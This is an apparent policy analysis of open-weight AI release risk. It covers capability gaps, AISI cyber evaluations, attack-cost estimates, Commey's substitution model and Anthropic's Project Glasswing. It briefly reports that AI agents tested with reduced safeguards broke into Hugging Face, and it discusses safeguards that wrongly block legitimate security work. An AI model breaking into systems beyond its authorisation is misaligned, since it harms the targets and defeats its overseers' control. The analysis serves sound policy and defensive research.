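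The case for openness is weaker in biology because, as Amodei argues, defences take much longer to organise than attacks. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers overnight. A vaccine has to go through trials and production, and most of that delay would remain even if every laboratory had its own copy of the model. A few extra months before release would also help vaccine developers much less than it would help software companies.

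Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The tests covered biology troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded in its report that releasing the weights could add new biological capabilities, and it released them.

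These results suggest that the open models of 2025 already had a good deal of expert knowledge, but also that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. A written test can't show whether a novice with the model could make a pathogen in a real laboratory.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a policy might try to control. One is the frontier, the best model at any given time, which costs more to train every year. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive at first, but the capability then gets cheaper and spreads. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple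 of years later.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that trying indefinitely to keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

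The distinction separates the danger from rival states from the danger from criminals fairly well. An army needs a better model than its opponent's, so last year's best model loses much of its value. A criminal attacking a clinic that runs old software only needs a model good enough to break into that clinic. It stays good enough until someone fixes the software, even if much better models exist by then.

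AISI's tests give some idea of how quickly the price of a fixed capability can fall. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and cost $6.12 per task, only about 2.5 times less than Opus 4.6's $15.17. These are advertised prices, so they reflect what each company chose to charge as well as the cost of running its model.

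Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might, for instance, help power companies rework their security, or screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers keep new frontier models private for some months or years and that researchers get better at predicting dangerous capabilities.

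She therefore agrees with many supporters of open models that nobody can contain a fixed level of capability forever, but she doesn't conclude that developers should publish immediately. She thinks a delay is valuable if people use it, though she admits it may be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive at once.

She also worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, shows how much a model's hacking ability can depend on how people run it. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, it went from handling hacking tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours to ones that would take 10.5 hours. If someone finds a better method after release, attackers can use it on weights they already have, and the buffer for that capability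 ends without anyone publishing a new model.

### How far behind are open models?

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers usually take an open model, find the first closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, did this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

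Other estimates of the general gap are longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

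In AISI's July tests, open-weight models trailed closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and repeated the figure in its October newsletter. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged.

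| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, on Interconnects | April 2026 | General ability, starting when a closed lab has it | 6 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Amodei | July 2026 | General ability of China's best models | "A few months" |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
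| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking by Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Some of these estimates disagree because they use different start or end points. Lambert counts from when a closed lab has a capability, which may be months before customers can use it. Raschka counts from the public launch and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

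The gap also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no better open model came out in between, the gap would have grown to about 195 days just before the new release and then dropped to 64. Estimates of two months and six months could therefore both be correct for the same year.

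The gap tends to be longer for hacking than for general ability, and longer still for attacks with many steps. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only got as far as a model that was almost seven months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

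A gap in months says little about how much better the closed models are, which also depends on how fast models improve. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task that models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were 5.7 months behind. An open model could therefore handle tasks about

2^(5.7 ÷ 5.7) = 2

times shorter than the best closed model could. If progress sped up until the doubling time was half as long, the same gap in months would mean tasks four times shorter. The hacking ability that anyone can download would still be rising faster than before.

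### Kimi K3 and its successor

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much bigger gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models than Raschka's figure of 95 days might suggest.

ExploitBench tested the models on writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants on the target. The most capable closed models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

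The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at most other things. This may be partly because it relied heavily on distillation, and safeguards on the original model can spoil the hacking answers that are copied. Still, it was clearly better at hacking than earlier open models. The security company Irregular has a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could also solve some by the summer, according to Irregular's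 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

A success rate of one in ten may be too low for a spy agency that needs to get into one particular ministry, but it could be enough for a ransomware gang, which can choose from thousands of possible victims. At the same rate, a gang that attacked 50 real networks would expect to get into five. The real rate would probably be lower, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first.

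Kimi K3.1 Pro was a bigger step. On 8 December AISI reported that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached this level before. In one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better.

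Neither model could complete AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, but by then two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company. They also do not show that it has caught up at writing browser exploits, which is a different skill from working through a network.

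### Can small attackers afford the largest models?

Some supporters of open models reply that the most capable ones are too big for ordinary criminals to run. Lambert made this argument about Mythos. Tse and colleagues agree that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and needs about 64 high-end chips, which few small criminals own.

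A gang doesn't need to own the chips, though. Renting 64 at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $256 an hour, and the gang could stop paying once the attack was over. It could also pay a company that already runs the model and charges by the token. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, three successes in ten attempts would cost about $140 each.

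If an attacker pays to use an open model by the token, the company running it could notice the misuse and stop it. But many companies can run the same model, so the attacker only has to find a careless one. Renting chips costs more and takes more skill, but it lets the attacker use a version without safeguards and makes the activity harder to detect.

Spending more on tokens can also make up for some of a model's weakness. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled the length of task it could handle, which is more than the twofold difference between open and closed models. If open models respond the same way, an attacker could make up for the gap by letting a cheaper open model work for longer.

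The cost argument is strongest just after release, for attackers who want a private copy of the largest model. It weakens as smaller models catch up and prices fall. It was never a good argument about the cost of a single attack, and it is weakest in biology, where someone who wants advice on a laboratory procedure may need only a few thousand tokens. That person would still need materials and practical skill, and a cheaper model doesn't make those easier to get.

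### How long would a state have the model to itself?

If a state stole a closed model on the day its developer launched it, anyone else could download a model of similar general ability about two to six months later, based on the 2026 evidence. For similar hacking ability, it would take about four to seven months. A state that stole the model before launch would also have it for the time between the theft and the launch.

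Mythos is a good test, because AISI had warned in July that earlier trends were no guide to whether open models would repeat its jump in hacking ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by November anyone could download a model that matched its successor, Mythos 5, on AISI's new simulated networks. A state that had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had it for about seven months before the open model was available. The NCSC expects open models to catch up in the same way with the best closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027.

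The state could keep some advantages for longer. An open model may match the stolen one on most attacks and still fail at the hardest, as Kimi K3 did with browser exploits. And if the state used those seven months to find a way to break a cipher, others would still have to make the same discovery themselves, even after a comparable model was published.

Publishing a frontier model on its launch day would give everyone else these months too, but publishing a weaker one may change very little. Ergo became the best American open-weight model when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on Raschka's index and had already been available for four weeks.

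That comparison also shows how much the delay depends on a few Chinese companies. On 3 December the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed models, and the best American one 177 days. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing their strongest models, a state with a stolen model might have it to itself for about three months longer.

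## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model delays each group for as long as that group needs to find a substitute. Commey's paper expresses this idea mathematically and uses it to test the claim that defenders lose more than states when a model is withheld. The claim holds for the values Commey chose. But opportunistic attackers gain even more from release than defenders do, and the choice between publishing and withholding depends heavily on how much harm those attackers would do.

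### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the misuse it adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or other tools. A model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia gives the same facts.

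To estimate marginal risk, an analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for that, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce. They made the judgement about software flaws in early 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had used an open model to find flaws automatically. Models have become far better at finding flaws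 since then.

The answer also depends on the baseline used to measure a model's added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Against the second baseline, each new model can look safe while total risk keeps growing. If each release added 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, ten releases would add 63 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release only against the previous one.

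Some developers already reason this way about their competitors. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no shared baseline, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline. The argument that states "will have it anyway" can also reinforce itself, because a developer who publishes on the grounds that substitutes exist creates another substitute for the next developer to cite.

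Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method could not determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits or account for what people lose when a developer withholds it. Commey tries to do both.

### Three groups, four policies

Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers, and the many scattered defenders, such as small utilities and volunteers who maintain free software. The sophisticated adversaries include organised criminal groups as well as states.

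The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and lets customers use the model on its servers. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access to the model and publishes the weights later. Under safeguarded open weights, it immediately publishes the weights of a model trained to refuse some requests. Under minimally restricted open weights, it immediately publishes the weights of a model with few safeguards.

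If the developer withholds the weights, each group looks for a substitute and finds one at a constant rate, written λ (lambda). The chance that the group has a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, which matters for everything that follows.

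Because the adversaries' rate is higher, they will on average have a substitute first. To measure how much this is worth to them, Commey adds up each group's access over all future time and gives later access less weight. The discount rate ρ (rho) is 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ then spends 1/(ρ + λ) discounted years without one. The adversaries' advantage under restriction is the defenders' time without a substitute minus their own:

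1/(ρ + λ_D) − 1/(ρ + λ_S) = (λ_S − λ_D) ÷ [(ρ + λ_D)(ρ + λ_S)],

where S stands for sophisticated adversaries and D for defenders. The part in square brackets is always positive, so the advantage is positive exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey's rates give 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18 years, or about two months of access. That is a small advantage, and it would belong to the defenders if they found substitutes faster.

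### What release adds for each group

Release gives everyone the weights at once, so it raises a group's chance of having access at time t by e^(−λt), the probability that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute themselves, so their rate of obtaining one, λ, is close to zero unless somebody else publishes a comparable model.

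| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year if the developer withholds | Points release adds at three months | At one year | At three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 79 | 39 | 6 |
| Defenders | 50% | 84 | 50 | 12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |

The one-year figures support the argument about states. Release adds 50 points for defenders and 39 for sophisticated adversaries, so defenders lose more when the developer withholds the model. But the argument leaves out the group in the last row, which gains about two and a half times as much from release as the sophisticated adversaries do.

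Thirty-nine points is also a large gain for an adversary. Three months after launch, when few groups have found a substitute, release adds nearly as much for sophisticated adversaries as for defenders. Release therefore helps a rival in those first months, which may matter most to someone worried about a race between states.

Access is also worth more to some groups than others. Commey multiplies each chance by how useful the model is to that group, using 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. At one year, release then adds almost the same amount for both, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were about 30 per cent more useful to adversaries than to defenders, release would help adversaries more, even though they find substitutes faster. This could easily be true in biology, where defences are slow to organise.

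Withholding a model may not delay defenders more than attackers, either. A bank can open an account with a closed model's developer on launch day, while a foreign spy has to steal the weights or use a reseller to hide their identity. Commey replies that some defenders can't afford an account or don't qualify for one, and that safeguards may block requests from the rest.

The best example of such refusals came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused requests that contained real attack commands, so it finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Nobody has compared the models under matched conditions or counted how often such refusals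 happen. GLM-5.2 was an open model some months behind the frontier, so the case supports having capable open models available but doesn't show that defenders needed the weights of the best model.

### Stopping one route of several

An adversary's rate combines all the routes it can take. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ_S = λ_theft + λ_distillation and bought access + λ_home development.

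Suppose the rate for theft is 0.30 a year and the rates for the other two routes are 0.40 and 0.25. These values are invented, but they add up to Commey's 0.95. Theft would be the first route to succeed in about 32 per cent of cases. If perfect security stopped theft and nothing else changed, the total rate would fall to 0.65. The average wait for a substitute would rise from 1.05 to 1.54 years, and the chance of one within a year would fall from 61 to 48 per cent.

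Perfect security would add only six months to adversaries' average wait, but it would bring their rate below the defenders' 0.70, so withholding would delay adversaries more than defenders. Blocking several routes together also adds more delay than the sum of blocking each one alone. Stopping only distillation and bought access would raise the average wait to 1.82 years, while also stopping theft would raise it to four years, because adversaries would have only home development left.

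A real adversary would probably put more effort into whatever route was still open. The sum also treats the routes as equally good, although a thief gets the actual model and the other routes usually lead to something weaker or more restricted. For tasks that only the best model can do, stopping theft may therefore be worth more than six months' delay.

### When does release beat withholding?

In a simplified version where harm grows in proportion to capability, Commey proves that there can be a threshold for λ_S. Below it, controlled access is better for society, and above it, release is. The result is easier to understand if it is rearranged. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let G be everything else that changes with release, which means the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse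 and losses that nobody can reverse. Release is better when

G > H × ρ/(ρ + λ_S).

The fraction is the share of H, the harm from sophisticated adversaries, that withholding prevents. At Commey's values it is 0.35 ÷ 1.30, or 27 per cent. It would be zero if those adversaries could get a substitute instantly.

The threshold depends on the ratio of G to H. If G is a fifth of H, release is better when adversaries take less than about nine months on average to find a substitute. If G is a tenth of H, the average must be less than four months.

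G is negative when opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the gains to defenders and everyone else. There is then no threshold, and withholding is better even if every hostile state has the model on launch day. Fast theft alone therefore never justifies release. Anyone arguing for release must also show that G is positive, which depends on the effects on criminals, hospitals and software maintainers, not on state theft.

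If G is larger than H, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. Commey shows that G grows when defenders help one another, for example when one team's patch protects thousands of others, as long as release reaches more defenders than controlled access would.

### The four policies compared

Commey compares all four policies using a version in which harm rises faster as attackers pull ahead of defenders. The scores below are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

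| Policy | Defenders reached, relative to open release | Other benefits per year | Irreversible losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18% | 0.08 | None | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | 48% during the window | 0.17 during the window | 0.38, when the window ends | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 100% | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 100% | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

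The defender-first window comes out best by a narrow margin, at a length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

Safeguards account for much of the difference between the last two rows. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse even though a skilled user can remove them, and that they make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. With the other values unchanged, safeguarded open weights score worse than controlled access if safeguards deter less than about 42 per cent of this misuse.

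Real safeguards may well fall short of that. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Its testers are experts, so a casual user might give up sooner. But if published models refuse so little, the last row may describe them better than the row above it, and at Commey's own values the last row is the worst of the four policies.

### When does a head start help defenders?

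*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) explains why defenders need a head start. It treats each software flaw as a race in which the attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it and write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch.

They estimated each side's weekly chance of completing each step with a given AI model. If both sides have Mythos Preview, their estimates imply that the attacker needs about seven weeks and the defender needs about ten to ship the patch, plus the nine for installation. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need almost twelve weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview would ship the patch first.

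Giving both sides a better model doesn't necessarily help defenders. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and hardly changed how well defenders did overall. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders alone for 24 weeks made attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once. The exact length of this head start isn't reliable, because the weekly probabilities came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and the result also depends on an assumed penalty for delay. A head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of test runs for each new model.

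Their calculation assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release. A state that steals the model on the first day would cancel the head start. Commey drops this assumption and asks how likely defenders are to deploy protection before adversaries have a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance is

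μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if the window never closes. The second part accounts for the window closing before anyone has finished. Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. Defenders then win 42 per cent of the time with a three-month window and 70 per cent with a one-year window. A longer window hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed 72 per cent.

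If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window would do no better. Commey therefore suggests tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. A real example of a window is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.

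Neither paper accounts for leaks from the chosen defenders. Adding partners protects more systems but also gives spies more targets. If each partner raised the adversaries' rate by 0.02 a year, fifty partners would raise it from 0.95 to 1.95, and the chance that the one-year window succeeds would fall from 70 to 56 per cent. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting partners use the model there.

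### How much do the results depend on the inputs?

Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges that seemed reasonable. Safeguarded open weights ranked best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

These percentages are not the chance that each policy is right, since nobody knows how likely each combination is. They also depend on the ranges. Controlled access came first 7.7 per cent of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

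Over Commey's ranges, how often controlled access won depended more on opportunistic misuse, by people who could not steal a model themselves, than on how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access won 2.5 per cent of combinations when misuse was lowest and 38.2 per cent when it was highest. It won 25.3 per cent when adversaries found substitutes slowest and 12.9 per cent when they found them fastest. Most of the debate about theft is therefore about substitution speed, the less influential of the two inputs.

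Commey also ran the comparison with delays between a model's publication and its use. Immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first window only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did. A state agency with its own data centre has a clear advantage over a small utility in getting a model working quickly.

A constant rate means that a group that has not yet found a substitute has the same chance of finding one each week. If the average wait were five months, the group would have an 18 per cent chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 9 per cent chance of still being without one after a year. Distillation and training take time, so success in the first month is less likely than this, but a state that has already broken into the developer's network might succeed on the first day.

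**Independent searches.** Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute is independent of the others'. But when Moonshot publishes a model, every group gets a substitute on the same day. If a comparable open model will appear in five months, a typical lag for hacking ability, withholding today's model delays opportunistic attackers by about five months. The "nearly 100" in the table would then be correct at three months, but the figure would be close to zero at one year. Defenders would face the same delay, so the groups would differ only in what they could do during those five months.

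This helps the case for openness because it limits how much harm withholding can prevent. It also makes the developer's choice matter less for everyone, including the defenders whom restriction supposedly harms.

**All-or-nothing access.** In Commey's calculation, a group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing. Real substitutes are often good at some tasks and poor at others. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the frontier on short hacking tasks than on long ones. If a sophisticated adversary's substitute were only 60 per cent as useful as the original, release would add 63 points at one year instead of 39, because even an adversary with a substitute would gain something. Commey's method therefore probably underestimates how much states gain from release, especially for the hardest tasks.

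A single rate for sophisticated adversaries also hides large differences, since a criminal syndicate or a poorer state has fewer ways to obtain a model than China does. In one boundary case in the paper, the adversary's rate is 0.2 a year and the defenders' is 1.5, so release raises the adversary's chance of having the model within a year by 82 percentage points and the defenders' by 22. The claim that withholding sets defenders back more would be badly wrong for that adversary, even if it were correct for China.

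### What researchers would need to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and at what cost;
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection;
- how many attackers only public release would equip, and how much harm they would do;
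- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders involved, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model into an attack or a defence;
- how often developers' safeguards block legitimate security work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Researchers most often measure the gap between the release dates of open and closed models, but this gap doesn't show how long withholding a model delays a particular group. A group may take months to get a downloaded model working, or it may have had a stolen copy all along. Commey proposes recording when the developer announced each model, when customers could use it, when the weights came out, and when each kind of user had it running. The first three dates are easy to find. For example, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, while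 Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. The date when each kind of user had the model running matters most, but it is rarely public.

Organisations already hold some of the other numbers. Developers could count how often they refuse legitimate security teams and how long they take to grant an exception. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to pass software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. Gold Eagle could record how long the fixes take, but the announcement gave no such figures.

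Developers have reasons to favour particular answers, though. Keeping a model closed protects subscription income, while publishing one can win users and undercut a competitor, even though other people are harmed by misuse. Outside researchers would therefore need enough access to check the numbers.

The number of newly equipped attackers will be the hardest to estimate. Investigators could try by comparing attacks before and after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in November 2026, which first let anyone download a model that good. They would have to find out which model each attacker used, and they would still have to guess how many would have managed with an older one.

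## What happens when only a few chosen parties get the model?

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a trial of giving a model to chosen defenders first. The defenders found serious flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them. A few people outside the chosen group were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and two months later the US government barred all foreigners from using its successor. Restricting a model to a few holders also gives them power over everyone else, and the most powerful of them are the hardest to cut off.

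### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of them needed the weights, because they sent requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company ran. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, see what they did and disconnect them.

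Some governments got early access to the model, but most of Europe had to wait. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), two sources said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and British agencies had access through the AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic but could not test the model. The Dutch agency said it was hard to verify what the flaws meant without technical details, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*.

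US intelligence agencies also tried the model on their own secret systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who made a more modest claim. The official said the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time.

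### What the defenders fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

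Cloudflare and Mozilla can repair their own code as soon as they learn of a flaw. Much of the software that everyone else builds on is open-source, and often volunteers maintain it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Outside experts or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
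| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 flaws to maintainers without checking them first, because some maintainers preferred that. Maintainers had fixed only 14 per cent of the 530, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance puts the share fixed at about 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596.

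Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. It also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with so few patches. The average presumably covers only flaws already repaired, which would be the quickest to fix.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier suspects "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic won't release details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence that it is better at writing exploits is strong, but Epoch AI also found its practical advantage in finding flaws unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that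 eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But a model that is pointed at a known bug may have a much easier task than one that has to find the bug in the first place.

Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product also patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Volunteers with a backlog of bug reports may benefit more from help with repairs than from early access to a model that finds more bugs.

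### How long the head start lasted

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the public got a model of the same class nine weeks after the April announcement. Some partners had started several weeks before the announcement. Others had hardly any time before the public release, because Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, only on 2 June. Each of these had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

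Nine weeks is less than the 90 days conventionally allowed for fixing a flaw. It is also less than half the 19 weeks that Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply it takes for defenders to ship a patch and users to install it.

But Fable 5 did not give attackers everything the partners had, because its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, along with many harmless ones, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For hacking without those safeguards, a better end date for the partners' head start is 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newest simulated networks. That gave the first partners a lead of about 30 weeks and the June group about 22. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, so the first open one arrived slightly early.

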